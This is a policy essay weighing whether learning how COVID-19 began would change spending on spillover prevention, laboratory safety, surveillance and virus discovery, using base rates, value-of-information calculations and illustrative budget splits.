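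Newer evidence supports the view that the 1977 virus had been through a laboratory. For a 2026 study in *Cell*, researchers looked for signs of unusual natural selection in viruses shortly before they caused outbreaks in people. UC San Diego's *Recent Pandemic Viruses Jumped to Humans Without Prior Adaptation* reports that the 1977 virus had changed in the way viruses do when scientists grow them in cells or laboratory animals, but SARS-CoV-2 had not. That is evidence against an accident with a virus that scientists had grown for a long time, though a natural virus that escaped soon after collection might show no such signs. The study's senior author, Joel Wertheim, also thinks the 1977 pandemic may have come from a failed vaccine trial.

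Another account, *A self-fulfilling prophecy pandemic*, traces the release to a pandemic scare the year before. A small outbreak of swine flu at an American army base in 1976 led the United States, and then other countries, to work urgently on H1N1 vaccines. Researchers probably thawed old strains for this work, and one escaped and caused a pandemic.

I would side with Furmanski on the counting question.

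An unintended release during a vaccine trial is still a release arising from research, and this one spread worldwide. But it brought back an old, mild virus to which many people were already immune. There is no earlier case to use in estimating how often research causes a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19.

### How often spillovers become pandemics

Spillovers are far more common than pandemics. *Viral factors in influenza pandemic risk assessment* puts animal influenza infections in people at thousands or more per year, while a new strain begins sustained spread between people only a few times per century. Well under one in 10,000 of these infections therefore leads to a pandemic. A laboratory infection with a virus that already spreads well between people could be much more dangerous than a typical spillover, so the number of infections from each source is a poor guide to which is likelier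 to cause a pandemic.

Estimates of how often pandemics happen vary too:

- *Pandemic risk* uses six influenza pandemics since the 1700s, and cites a model that puts the risk of one on the scale of 1918 at 0.5–1% per year, or roughly 5–10% per decade.
- *Pandemic Risk Management for Public Health Care Schemes* finds between one and five recorded pandemics of all kinds per century, with an average of three. The average rises from two to four in the past 300 years.
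- *Global health 2050* counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19.

The differences come partly from what each source counts as a pandemic, and older records are bound to be less complete. COVID-19 adds one pandemic to the total however it began. Its origin affects only how the total divides between spillovers and accidents.

A rough calculation shows how much that division could change. Consider the influenza and coronavirus pandemics from 1950 to 2019. Those of 1957, 1968 and 2009 count as natural, and 1977 and COVID-19 are in dispute. To avoid treating either cause as impossible, give each an extra half a case to start with, which is a common choice when little else is known. If both disputed pandemics were accidents, research has 2.5 cases out of 6, so the chance that it causes the next pandemic is 42%. The other combinations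 work the same way:

| | COVID-19 was an accident | COVID-19 was a spillover |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 counts as an accident | 42% | 25% |
| 1977 is left out | 30% | 10% |

These figures are very uncertain because they rest on so few cases. Including HIV, which also came from animals, would lower all of them a little, and a different starting value would change them too, especially the 10%. But on this record, the estimated rate of laboratory-caused pandemics would be 1.7 times as high after proof of an accident as after proof of a spillover if 1977 counts, and three times as high if it does not. These ratios correspond to shapes of 1.5 and 0.5, while Alexander's numbers imply 2.5. To change their estimate as little as the person in his example does, someone would need more evidence than the history of pandemics provides.

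### Exceptions and objections

Alexander himself lists several exceptions. A government should still respond to a disaster that does not change its forecasts, for example by sending aid after a hurricane. An event can also remind people to update an estimate they have neglected for years. Or it can show that the model behind the estimate was wrong, as when a group that nobody expected to commit terrorism carries out an attack. He considers it more important than any of these that dramatic events can help people coordinate politically, but that is not a reason to change a probability estimate.

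The possibility of a flawed model matters for COVID-19 because an investigation that proved a laboratory accident would probably reveal more than the fact that one happened. If it found that a laboratory had hidden infections among its staff, there would be reason to distrust other laboratories' accident records. If it found that a worker had caught the virus during a routine procedure considered safe, that procedure would look more dangerous everywhere. An investigation that proved a spillover could be just as informative, for example if it found the virus on a kind of farm that nobody had been testing.

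Briggs makes the related objection that it is absurd to treat COVID-19 as "one extra data point", because both the evidence and the meaning of "lab leak" have changed so much since 2019. He thinks most people asked then for the chance of a leak would have said they had no idea, and would have been right. He is right that a single yes or no leaves out most of what people might learn. But a government still has to decide how much to spend on laboratory safety, and refusing to estimate the risk does not make that decision easier. Briggs also writes as if the evidence showed that researchers caused the pandemic, which it does not.

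Another objection is that there were decades of observations before COVID-19. Suppose someone finds Alexander's two theories equally likely in 1950 and updates on each decade after that. If 1977 counts as an accident, their estimate of the chance per decade of an accident that causes a pandemic is 19.9% just before the 2010s. It then rises to 26.4% if COVID-19 was an accident and falls to 18.3% if it was not. If 1977 does not count, the estimate starts the 2010s at 13.3%, then rises to 18.3% if COVID-19 was an accident and falls to 12.6% if it was not. One accident in seven decades gives 18.3% whichever pandemic it caused, so on these assumptions the origin of the 1977 pandemic matters as much as the origin of COVID-19.

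All these calculations also assume that accidents happen independently, so that one accident changes only our estimate of the underlying rate. In practice, whatever caused one accident may persist and cause another. The four SARS infections at the Beijing institute happened within about three months. Badly inactivated veterinary vaccines caused repeated outbreaks of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease of horses and people, from the late 1930s to the early 1970s. If a particular laboratory or wildlife supplier started COVID-19 and still works in the same way, a worldwide average would underestimate the risk from that source. But people may also become more careful after a disaster, which would make a repeat less likely.

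### When past rates are out of date

Past rates are a good guide only if conditions stay roughly the same, and conditions have changed. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* reports that recorded spillovers have been increasing by about 5% per year, doubling roughly every 14 years. Better detection probably explains some of the increase, but *Targeting Zoonotic Spillover Drivers for Global Pandemic Prevention* describes several reasons to expect a real increase, including habitat destruction, changes in livestock farming, global trade, and the hunting and eating of wild animals. If the whole trend were real, spillovers would now be about 3.6 times as frequent as their average over the past 70 years.

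Laboratory work has changed as well. The United States alone had 1,362 laboratories at biosafety level 3 in 2008, and Moodie and Evans expect the pandemic to lead to more high-containment laboratories. If the amount of dangerous work doubled and safety stayed the same, the expected number of accidents would double. That would be a bigger change than the 1.4-fold difference in Alexander's example, and it would happen even if COVID-19 came from an animal.

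## When would knowing the origin change how a prevention budget is divided?

A government with a limited budget might move money because of even a 1.4-fold difference in the estimated risk from laboratories. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, has pressed for an answer about the origin since the first year of the pandemic. In *To stop the next pandemic, we need to unravel the origins of COVID-19* (Relman, 2020), he complained that politics and poorly supported assumptions had impeded work on a critically important question. In May 2021 he helped organise the letter in which Bloom and colleagues called both theories viable.

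In an interview, Goldman's *5 Questions*, he said that evidence for a spillover should lead governments to reduce people's contact with high-risk animals, while evidence for a laboratory origin should lead to closer review of risky experiments and better laboratory safety. Both kinds of work are "resource intensive", so he thought it worth knowing which origin was more likely.

Moodie and Evans are right that animals would be as dangerous as before if COVID-19 turned out to be a laboratory accident. But prevention budgets are limited, so if laboratories turned out to be more dangerous than officials had thought, governments might have to spend less on preventing spillovers.

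Relman's argument needs a qualification, because a prevention budget should follow the likely causes of the next pandemic, and the cause of the last one is only a clue to those. Even if two pandemics since 1950 were research-related, that record would put the chance that research causes the next one at only about 42%. If COVID-19 were proven to have begun with a research accident, spillover would therefore probably still be the more likely cause of the next pandemic, but by a smaller margin.

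In *Testimony of David A. Relman, MD* (2021), Relman told a congressional subcommittee in July that he disagreed with people who say we already know enough to act against both dangers. Judging by history, he said, scientists will not seriously confront laboratory safety and risky research unless somebody forces them to. He also wanted them to discuss whether some experiments are too dangerous to do at all. This argument has little to do with probabilities. It implies that an inquiry might be useful even if it proved a spillover, as long as it made the laboratories' work public. But that is a reason to examine laboratories, which governments could do without asking how COVID-19 began.

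### Which danger is easier to reduce

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, asked how knowing the origin would change anyone's decisions. He concluded in *Wild vs lab?* (2021) that it would change nothing about managing the pandemic then under way. Gallo and Jamison, writing in Time, likewise asked what anyone would do differently about the Delta and Omicron variants. Gans thought the answer would have been more useful at the beginning, because prompt news of a lab escape would have alerted everyone sooner and led doctors to drop their mistaken assumptions about how the virus spread.

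He argued that proof of a laboratory accident would be "overwhelmingly good news" for future prevention. If the virus came from the wild, the options are unattractive. Killing bats would damage many ecosystems, and reducing pollution and climate change is an expensive way to manage pandemics. Regulating how people keep and eat wild animals is more promising, but customs differ greatly around the world and he did not expect a cheap solution. There are far fewer laboratories than wild animals, and people already control what happens in them. Overhauling how laboratories handle viruses would, he wrote, be "infinitely more doable than dealing with nature".

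That is surely an exaggeration. Gans himself says the rules would have to be global and override national authority, as with nuclear and chemical weapons, and that blame for a proven accident would make them harder to agree on. Human error also causes many laboratory infections, and no regulation will eliminate it. Nor does everyone think preventing spillovers is expensive. Axios' *New report calls for preventing human pandemics at the animal source* (2021) describes a Harvard-led task force that considered it the far cheaper way to prevent the next pandemic. Neither side gives figures that would let us directly compare a dollar spent on laboratories with a dollar spent on wildlife.

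Still, Gans has identified a factor that Relman's argument leaves out, which is tractability, or how much of a danger a given sum removes. A budget should depend on this as well as on how likely each danger is. Suppose that spillovers cause 0.4 pandemics per decade and laboratory accidents cause 0.2, and that a billion dollars would prevent either 1% of the spillovers or 5% of the accidents. The money would prevent 0.004 pandemics per decade if spent on spillovers and 0.010 if spent on laboratories. It should therefore go to laboratories first, even though spillovers cause twice as many pandemics.

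Learning the origin could affect either side of this calculation. Proof of an accident might make accidents seem more likely, and its details might show that such accidents are easier or harder to prevent than people had assumed.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists have a way of putting a figure on the benefit of finding something out. The value of information is the expected result of choosing after learning a fact, minus the expected result of the best choice available without learning it:

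E[max U(*a*, *θ*)] − max E[U(*a*, *θ*)]

Here *a* is the choice, *θ* is the unknown fact, U is how good the result is, and E is the average over the possible values of *θ*. In the first term the decision-maker learns *θ* before picking the best *a*, while in the second they have to pick one *a* for all values of *θ*. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* attributes the measure to Raiffa and Schlaifer, and notes that ecologists use it to work out when to stop monitoring and act.

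A tutorial for public-health researchers, *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health impact modelling* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), uses the example of an authority deciding whether to adopt a policy to cut traffic pollution. The policy must avert more than 500 strokes a year to justify its cost. The current estimate is 375, so the authority would reject it. If further research showed that the true figure was 600, the authority would adopt the policy and gain 100 averted strokes a year beyond the 500 needed to justify the cost. If the research showed that the true figure was 300, the authority would still reject the policy, and the research would have gained nothing.

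The formula also expresses the sure-thing principle numerically. If the same division of the money is best however COVID-19 began, the formula's two terms are equal and their difference is zero, even if the origin turns out to be surprising.

Information never has negative value for a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it, but it can when other people react to it. Gans worried that people would misdirect the blame for a laboratory accident, which could lead to violence or even war. Moodie and Evans feared that finger-pointing would make it harder for scientists in different countries to work together. In his testimony, Relman expected the opposite, since less uncertainty might mean less speculation and recrimination. Any of them could be right, and the budget calculation below leaves these effects out.

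### An illustrative budget

Suppose a government has 100 units of money to divide between spillover prevention (*s*) and laboratory safety (*l*). The expected number of pandemics per decade that remain after the spending is

0.40·exp(−*s*/50) + *r*·exp(−*l*/50)

Without any spending, there would be 0.40 spillover pandemics and *r* laboratory pandemics per decade. I first assume that the two dangers are equally tractable. The first 50 units spent on either one remove 63% of it, and the next 50 remove 63% of what is left. None of these numbers comes from a real budget.

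The values of *r* come from Alexander's example, in which a person expects 0.215 laboratory-caused pandemics per decade. Their estimate rises to 0.2765 if they learn that COVID-19 was a laboratory accident and falls to 0.198 if they learn that it was not. At the best split, the last unit spent on each danger removes the same amount of risk, since otherwise moving a unit from one to the other would reduce the total risk. With 100 units to spend, this gives *s* = 50 + 25·ln(0.40/*r*).

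| What the government knows | *r* | Best split (spillover : laboratory) | Remaining pandemics per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 was a spillover | 0.198 | 68 : 32 | 0.2071 |
| Origin unknown | 0.215 | 66 : 34 | 0.2158 |
| COVID-19 was an accident | 0.2765 | 59 : 41 | 0.2447 |

So the answer would decide where about 8 or 9 units in every 100 should go. The value of knowing it also depends on how probable each answer is. Alexander's figures are consistent only if the probability of an accident is 21.5%, which is close to the average of 21% that experts gave in a survey by Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024), *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

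A government that learns the origin before dividing the money can expect about 0.2152 pandemics per decade (0.215 × 0.2447 + 0.785 × 0.2071), compared with 0.2158 for one that has to choose without knowing. The difference, calculated before rounding, is about 0.00055 pandemics per decade.

That is one pandemic avoided in roughly 18,000 years. But if a pandemic costs $11–16 trillion, WHO's minimum estimate for COVID-19, even that small reduction is worth about $6–9 billion per decade. A $100 million inquiry would be well worth its cost if it were certain to find the origin and governments then reallocated their prevention budgets.

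Most of the gain from knowing the origin comes from the less likely answer, a laboratory. If the virus came from an animal, a government that chose 66 : 34 would be 2 units away from the best split and could expect about 0.0002 more pandemics per decade than with that split. If the virus came from a laboratory, the government would be 6 units away and could expect 0.0019 more.

Other improvements would help more than learning the origin. A government that split the money equally, without comparing the two dangers, would face about 0.0105 extra pandemics per decade, 19 times the increase from not knowing the origin. Adding a single unit to the budget would lower the risk almost four times as much as learning the origin would. On these numbers, a government that has never compared the two dangers should do that before it tries to find out how COVID-19 began.

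### Larger changes of estimate

Knowing the origin is much more useful to someone whose estimate of *r* would change a lot. The sceptic who was 95% sure before 2020 that laboratories were very safe would estimate *r* at 0.009 if COVID-19 was a spillover and 0.183 if it was an accident. With the lower estimate, they should spend all 100 units on spillovers, because even the hundredth unit spent there does more good than the first unit spent on laboratories. With the higher estimate, they should spend 70 units on spillovers and 30 on laboratories.

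The value of the answer to the sceptic depends on whether they consider an accident plausible. Before seeing any evidence about Wuhan, they put the chance of an accident at about 3.5%, and knowing the origin is worth 0.0013 pandemics per decade. If they then find evidence that raises the chance to 27%, knowing is worth about 0.010 pandemics per decade, some 18 times as much as in Alexander's example and more than $100 billion per decade. The answer is therefore worth most to people who thought laboratories were safe but have begun to doubt it. People who were already worried about accidents would be spending heavily on laboratory safety anyway.

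The illustration may also understate the effect for everyone else, because it leaves the spillover risk at 0.40 whatever investigators find. COVID-19 is one pandemic, so counting it as a laboratory accident means removing it from the spillover count. If the finding moves one pandemic per century between the two counts, the risks per decade would be 0.40 for spillovers and 0.20 for accidents after proof of a spillover, but 0.30 for each after proof of an accident. The best split of the budget would go from 67:33 to 50:50. If an accident still has a probability of 21.5%, knowing the answer is worth about 0.0022 pandemics per decade, four times the original figure.

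### If laboratory safety is cheaper

Gans believes laboratories are easier to make safe, but that doesn't always mean they should get more of the money. Suppose each unit spent on laboratories goes twice as far, so that 25 units do what 50 did before. The best split of the full 100 units is then 67 : 33 after proof of a spillover and 61 : 39 after proof of an accident, both within about two units of the original splits.

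Each unit of laboratory spending achieves more, which is a reason to spend more on laboratories. But the government also needs fewer units to remove most of the danger from them, and it can spend the rest on preventing spillovers. These effects nearly cancel, so the budget split changes little and the benefit is mainly lower risk. With the origin unknown, the remaining pandemics fall by a quarter, from 0.216 to 0.162 per decade.

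With only 20 units to spend, tractability matters much more. If the two dangers are equally tractable and the origin is unknown, all 20 units should go to preventing spillovers. If spending on laboratory safety is twice as effective, about 8 of the 20 should go to laboratories. A poorly funded programme has to look for the cheapest reductions in risk, and Gans's argument is strongest for such a programme.

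Gans's view that an accident would be good news depends on two assumptions. The first is that the finding moves one pandemic per century between the spillover and laboratory columns, and the second is that laboratory safety works twice as well as spillover prevention. Under both, the best possible budget leaves 0.158 pandemics per decade after proof of a spillover and 0.149 after proof of an accident. If the two dangers are instead equally tractable, the figures are 0.208 and 0.221, so an accident would be slightly bad news. It would also be bad news, even with the more effective safety measures, if proof of an accident made laboratories look more dangerous without making spillovers look any rarer.

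### Separate budgets

In practice, there may be nobody who can move 8 units between wildlife and laboratory measures. The agency that inspects wildlife farms usually has nothing to do with laboratory ventilation, and a research funder can't easily pay for changes to a market.

The origin can still matter when the budgets are separate. Suppose a legislature sets each budget on its own, adding money until another unit costs more than the harm it prevents. The spillover budget would then be the same under either finding, as long as the estimate of 0.40 did not change. But the laboratory budget should be about 17 units larger after proof of an accident than after proof of a spillover, which is twice the difference under a shared budget. The difference is larger because money for laboratories no longer has to come from spillover prevention. The origin is irrelevant to separate budgets only when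 habit or law fixes each one regardless of the finding.

The boundary between the budgets also depends on how people classify an accident. In Current Affairs' *How Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Start?* (2022), the molecular biologist Alina Chan says she sorts the possible origins by the measures that would have prevented them. She therefore counts it as research-related if a scientist was infected while sampling in a bat cave, even if a villager could have caught the same virus there. This makes sense for budgeting, since the body that funds the expedition can pay for its safety or cancel it. But proof of such an infection would be a poor reason to spend more on sealed laboratories.

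### Budgets that are too small

Another reply is that both kinds of prevention are underfunded enough that both budgets should grow. At the hearing where Relman testified, the chair of the House Science Committee said the possibility of an animal origin called for wider surveillance of animal diseases, and the possibility of a laboratory leak for better biosafety. Chan, who leans towards a laboratory origin, also says in her Current Affairs interview that regulation of research need not wait for proof.

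The costs of a pandemic make this plausible. In the illustration, adding one unit to a budget of 100 prevents about 0.002 pandemics per decade, which is worth at least $24 billion. If a unit costs less than that, the budget is too small regardless of how COVID-19 began.

Both budgets should grow, but the government still has to decide which to increase first. If it starts by spending equal amounts on the two dangers, the first 18 units of new money should go to spillovers under either of Alexander's estimates, because spillover is the larger danger. Knowing the origin would not affect how those units are spent, but it would affect the next ones. If COVID-19 was an accident, the government should then divide new money equally between the two, but if it was a spillover, the next 17 units should also go to spillovers. Replying that both budgets should grow is therefore enough when the increase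 is modest, or when it can bring both programmes up to the level they would need under either finding. For increases in between, officials still have to choose how to divide the money.

A government that sets its budget every year can adopt the 66:34 split now and adjust it if investigators learn more about how COVID-19 began.

### When an inquiry cannot get the evidence

So far I have assumed that an inquiry would find the answer. Jackson and colleagues distinguish the value of perfect information from the value of a particular study, which may leave a lot of uncertainty. A study is worth paying for only if the expected benefit from a better decision exceeds what the study costs.

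There are good reasons to expect an inquiry into COVID-19 to fall short. Casadevall, Weiss and Imperiale (2021), in *Can Science Help Resolve the Controversy*, thought that scientific studies were unlikely to give a definitive answer, because science can provide only probabilities. Better technology may not help much, since EPTA's *Pandemic Origins*, a summary for policymakers, attributes delays in such investigations to a lack of access to biological samples and too few trained investigators. According to Bannan, the Wuhan police suppressed the exchange of information between doctors early in the outbreak, which interfered with contact tracing. Records of some contacts may therefore never have existed, and opening China's archives would not provide them.

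Relman answered that an investigation can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose an inquiry could only move the probability of an accident from 21.5% to either 50% or 10%. In the original illustration, it would be worth about a fifth as much as a definite answer, or $1–2 billion per decade. An inquiry with a one-in-ten chance of settling the matter, and which otherwise revealed nothing, would be worth a tenth as much as a definite answer. Either inquiry could easily justify its cost, again assuming that governments would act on the result.

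He also told Stanford Magazine's *Germ Theories* (2021) that an investigation would be worthwhile even if China refused to take part, because scientists and doctors elsewhere have useful information in "all kinds of nooks and crannies". SAGO's failure to settle the question four years later should lower expectations for another inquiry that relies on the same published work, though there may still be evidence to find outside China. A new inquiry would be much easier to justify if it had a specific new source, such as a former official's records or untested stored samples.

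The value of an inquiry also depends on what kind of answer it is likely to produce. In his testimony, Relman hoped that understanding how an outbreak began would allow governments to design targeted measures. Suppose investigators learned enough about what went wrong to make all spending against whichever danger caused the outbreak 10% more effective. In the original illustration, that would prevent a further 0.012 pandemics per decade, about 22 times as many as learning only whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. Ten per cent may be too optimistic, since a lesson from one farm or laboratory may not apply to many others, but even a 1% improvement would prevent about twice as many pandemics as learning only the type of origin. An inquiry that could identify the farm, or the procedure that failed, would be a much better use of money than one that could only increase confidence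 in one origin or the other.

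## Which surveillance, containment and research measures depend on the origin?

Spillover prevention and laboratory safety are each a collection of measures, and the origin matters far more to some of them than to others. A budget split such as 66:34 doesn't show these differences. Proof of a laboratory accident would hardly change how hospitals look for new diseases, but it might move some testing from animal markets to laboratory staff. It might also persuade a government to stop funding the collection of bat viruses, because collecting them could start the next pandemic.

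### After the first infection

Hospital surveillance means looking for clusters of patients with similar symptoms and testing them to find the cause. It can be cheap. *Ecology and economics for pandemic prevention* (Dobson, Pimm and colleagues, 2020) describes a project in Bangladesh that spent $200,000 a year looking for Nipah virus, a bat virus that kills most of the people it infects there. The project tripled the number of spillovers that doctors detected. *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics* (Bernstein, Ando and colleagues, 2022), by many of the same researchers, estimates that a larger programme for 31 countries would cost $217–279 million a year, including $15.5 million for isolating and quarantining people in small, early outbreaks.

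The method is the same under either origin, but the choice of hospitals depends somewhat on which origin one has in mind. Bernstein and colleagues picked countries where new diseases seem likely to emerge from wildlife, such as Cambodia and Liberia. Their list does not include the United States, which has many high-containment laboratories. Someone more worried about laboratory accidents would add hospitals in cities with such laboratories.

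Sewage surveillance doesn't require anyone to see a doctor. People infected with many viruses shed them in their faeces, so a sample from a treatment plant can reveal an outbreak while most patients are still at home. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* estimates that each dollar spent returns $3–5 for sewage surveillance, $2–3 for contact tracing and other rapid response, and $2–5 for developing vaccines in advance. Several of these figures come from models, so they are rough.

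An outbreak's origin affects containment only in the first few days. If a laboratory reports an accident at once, health officials know which pathogen to test for, who was exposed and whom that person has met. After a spillover, they usually have to work this out from a cluster of sick people. Proof that COVID-19 began with an unreported accident would strengthen the case for compulsory, immediate reporting, but it would not change the work of contact tracers and quarantine officers.

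Coronavirus vaccines are worth developing in advance under either account of the origin, because COVID-19 showed that a coronavirus can cause a pandemic however the first person caught it. Researchers can design a vaccine for a family of viruses and adapt it when a new member appears. Such work is fairly expensive. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled $766 million in contracts for mRNA vaccines against potential pandemic influenza viruses, according to KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity*. The origin might affect which virus families researchers should work on next, since the viruses that laboratories store are not always the ones that wild animals are most likely to pass on.

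Clean indoor air is the measure that depends least on the origin. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or inactivate airborne viruses before other people breathe them in, and they would work equally well whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory. They also reduce influenza and colds, so they bring some benefit every winter.

A government can fund these measures without taking sides on how the pandemic began, and international bodies seem to prefer them. *Prevention of zoonotic spillover* (2023) observes that the World Bank's Pandemic Fund and the draft international pandemic agreement focused mainly on detecting and responding to human illness. Bernstein and colleagues "sharply disagree" with plans that begin only after people get sick. They have a point, since SARS-CoV-2 spread around the world despite contact tracing and quarantine. But preventing the first infection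 requires some idea of where it will happen.

### Where to look for early infections

The most detailed plan for finding spillovers early comes from 14 scientists who began work in 2020 as a task force of the Lancet COVID-19 Commission. They believe the virus reached people through the wildlife trade. Their paper, *Pandemic origins and a One Health approach to preparedness and prevention* (Keusch, Amuasi and colleagues, 2022), proposes "smart surveillance" concentrated on places where people have close contact with animals likely to carry dangerous viruses. Officials would test the animals and the hunters, farmers, transporters and market workers who handle them. They could also test manure pits and waste water from markets.

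Where officials test animals matters more than how many they test. Chinese investigators tested more than 80,000 animals for SARS-CoV-2 and did not find the virus. Keusch and colleagues point out that most were livestock or zoo animals, and that some came from areas where nobody has found closely related bat viruses. Until investigators identify the animal and the farms it came from, officials have to spread their tests across many species. China's wildlife farms and markets employed about 14 million people in 2016, so nobody can regularly test every farm and market.

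An employer can store a blood sample from each laboratory worker on the first day and take another after any unexplained illness. If only the later sample contains antibodies to a virus that the laboratory studies, the worker was probably infected in between. The same procedure works for field teams. So few people handle dangerous viruses that a government could afford to test all of them even if COVID-19 came from a market. Proof that it came from a research accident would be a reason to test more often, and perhaps to let an outside body hold the samples.

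The case for testing at markets therefore depends more on the origin than the case for testing in laboratories. Market testing costs more, and it works much better when officials know which animals to test. But even proof of a laboratory accident would not justify abandoning it. The virologist Angela Rasmussen, quoted in The New Republic, considers large pig farms in the United States a known risk too, since influenza can multiply there and then infect people.

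### The wildlife trade, farms and forests

Dobson and colleagues estimated what it would cost each year to prevent spillovers at their source, in 2020 dollars:

| Measure | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Ending the trade in wild meat in China | $19.4 billion |
| Halving tropical deforestation | $1.53–9.59 billion |
| Reducing spillover through livestock | $476–852 million |
| Monitoring the wildlife trade | $250–750 million |
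| Early detection and control | $217–279 million |
| Other programmes to reduce spillover, mainly virus discovery | $120–340 million |
| Total | $22.0–31.2 billion |

To judge whether this is worth paying, they compared the cost with the expected damage it would prevent:

*C* = Δ*P* × *D*

Here *C* is the yearly cost, Δ*P* is the reduction in the yearly probability of a pandemic like COVID-19, and *D* is the damage such a pandemic does. In their most likely scenario, *C* is $30.7 billion and *D* is $11.5 trillion, so the measures pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly probability by about 0.27 percentage points. If that probability starts at 1%, the measures must prevent 27% of such pandemics. With other assumptions, the required share ranges from 12% to 76%.

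The calculation treats COVID-19 as a spillover. Suppose proof of an accident halved the estimated risk of a natural pandemic on this scale, to 0.5% a year. Halving is plausible because COVID-19 is one of the two deadliest fast-spreading outbreaks since 1918, along with that year's influenza. The package would then have to prevent 53% of spillover pandemics instead of 27%, which would be hard to achieve.

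Most of the difficulty comes from the ban on China's wild-meat trade. The other measures together cost $2.6–11.8 billion a year, and even at the lower risk of 0.5%, they would need to prevent only 5–21% of spillover pandemics. The ban alone would have to prevent 17% if the risk is 1%, and 34% if it is 0.5%, so the origin matters most for the most expensive measure. The ban's estimated cost is probably too high, though, because it is close to the industry's entire annual turnover of about $20 billion, and people who stopped farming wildlife would presumably produce something else.

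Bernstein and colleagues used a century of data to compare the cost of prevention with the expected losses. They put the cost at about $20 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $212 billion in economic losses they expected each year and about a twentieth of their lowest valuation of the lives lost. They expected new animal viruses to kill an average of 3.3 million people a year, or 0.4 million if they left out the 1918 influenza.

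Bell, von Agris and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, object to both estimates. They lean towards a research origin for COVID-19, and argue that the case for spending so much on spillover depends on assuming a natural one. They also consider the 1918 flu pandemic a poor guide, because most of the deaths were probably caused by secondary bacterial infections, which antibiotics can now treat.

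How much the first objection matters depends on the second. Bernstein and colleagues list deaths in each outbreak in proportion to the world population at the time. COVID-19 accounts for 1.6% of the total using the 4 million deaths they counted by July 2021, and about 8% using WHO's later estimate of at least 20 million. Anyone who accepts 1918 as a guide can therefore leave COVID-19 out and get nearly the same answer. But without 1918, COVID-19 accounts for 44% of the remaining deaths, so people who share Bell's doubts about 1918 have much more reason to care how COVID-19 began.

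Bell and colleagues also say that COVID-19 is the only fast-spreading outbreak other than influenza to have killed more than 15,000 people in the past century. If COVID-19 began with an accident, all recent fast-spreading pandemics of natural origin have been influenza, which usually reaches people through birds and pigs. That would be a reason to move money from wildlife markets to poultry and pig farms. The move would change which animals inspectors visit first, but it would not save much, since the livestock programme costs under $1 billion a year.

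Wildlife trade policy would also depend on the details of a spillover. China permanently banned eating most land wildlife in February 2020, but exempted animals farmed for fur, including raccoon dogs, mink and foxes, all of which can catch SARS-CoV-2. If the virus came from a fur farm, the ban left out the farms most in need of regulation. Keusch and colleagues think changing the trade is more likely to work than banning it, because eating wildlife is a centuries-old practice for many people. They suggest removing the riskiest species, separating wild-caught from farmed animals, and enforcing hygiene rules. Those steps cost less than a ban, so they are easier to justify whichever origin is correct.

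Forest protection hardly depends on the origin, because its carbon benefit could cover much or all of its cost. Dobson and colleagues argue that clearing forests brings people and livestock into contact with bats and other wildlife. They estimate that halving deforestation would also cut carbon emissions by 118 million tonnes a year, a benefit they value at $4.31 billion. That benefit alone would justify the policy at their lowest cost estimate, $1.53 billion. At their highest, $9.59 billion, pandemic prevention would have to justify the remaining $5.3 billion.

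Learning how COVID-19 began would probably do little to settle whether cutting down trees causes pandemics, unless investigators traced the virus to a recently cleared area. Bell and colleagues cite a review of 305 articles on changes in land use, of which 57% found more infectious disease, 10% found less and 30% found mixed effects. Malaria, for example, can rise while loggers are working at the forest's edge and then fall once the forest is gone.

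### Laboratory and field safety

None of the cost estimates above includes laboratories. That makes it hard to compare spillover prevention with laboratory safety, and it may partly explain why people who assume a spillover origin seldom discuss the trade-off. Keusch and colleagues say that acting on a wildlife origin "presents no conflict" with better biosafety. That is true of training, ventilation and accident reporting, which are worth having under either account, except that they compete with spillover prevention for money. The origin would mainly affect how strict and expensive the rules should be.

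In June 2021, the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s why you should care about the coronavirus lab leak theory* counted almost 60 biosafety level 4 laboratories, planned or operating, in 23 countries. Only about a quarter of those countries scored well on biosafety preparedness, and more than three quarters of the laboratories were in crowded urban areas. No international body could inspect them or enforce safety standards.

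Which rules to tighten depends on the kind of accident. If a natural virus escaped because staff handled it at biosafety level 2, governments should require a higher level for similar viruses. Changes to level-4 laboratories would not prevent a similar accident. If someone was infected during fieldwork, governments should improve the rules for fieldwork, which even the strictest biosafety guidelines barely covered.

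The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Virus Field Research* (2024) that each US agency that pays for fieldwork follows its own guidelines for reporting exposures and infections. GAO suggested common reporting guidelines, a risk assessment in each research proposal, and funding for technology that would let researchers handle and transport fewer live samples, such as methods for inactivating viruses in the field. Proof that COVID-19 began with an infection during fieldwork would make all of these measures more urgent, but they are cheap enough to adopt without it.

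### Collecting unknown animal viruses

For the measures discussed so far, the origin affects how much to do and where. Virus discovery is different because it might prevent pandemics or cause them. Researchers catch wild animals, take samples, look for genetic material from undescribed viruses, and try to judge which of these viruses could infect people. Some programmes also grow live viruses in a laboratory, which can reveal more than a genetic sequence but creates another risk that someone will be infected.

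Supporters hope that a catalogue of animal viruses would show where to concentrate prevention and help doctors identify a new disease quickly. It might also help researchers develop tests and vaccines before an outbreak. Keusch and colleagues give the example of bat coronaviruses that use the same human receptor as SARS-CoV-2. Scientists had already found these viruses, and researchers later used them to test whether vaccines and treatments work against a wide range of related viruses.

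Supporters also think the added danger is small compared with the danger from contact that already happens. Farmers, wildlife traders and tourists in bat caves usually have less training and protection than a research team. This is a good argument that the research adds few infections, but a weaker argument that it adds little pandemic risk, because a researcher may carry the virus straight to a large city or store it in a laboratory where other people will handle it for years.

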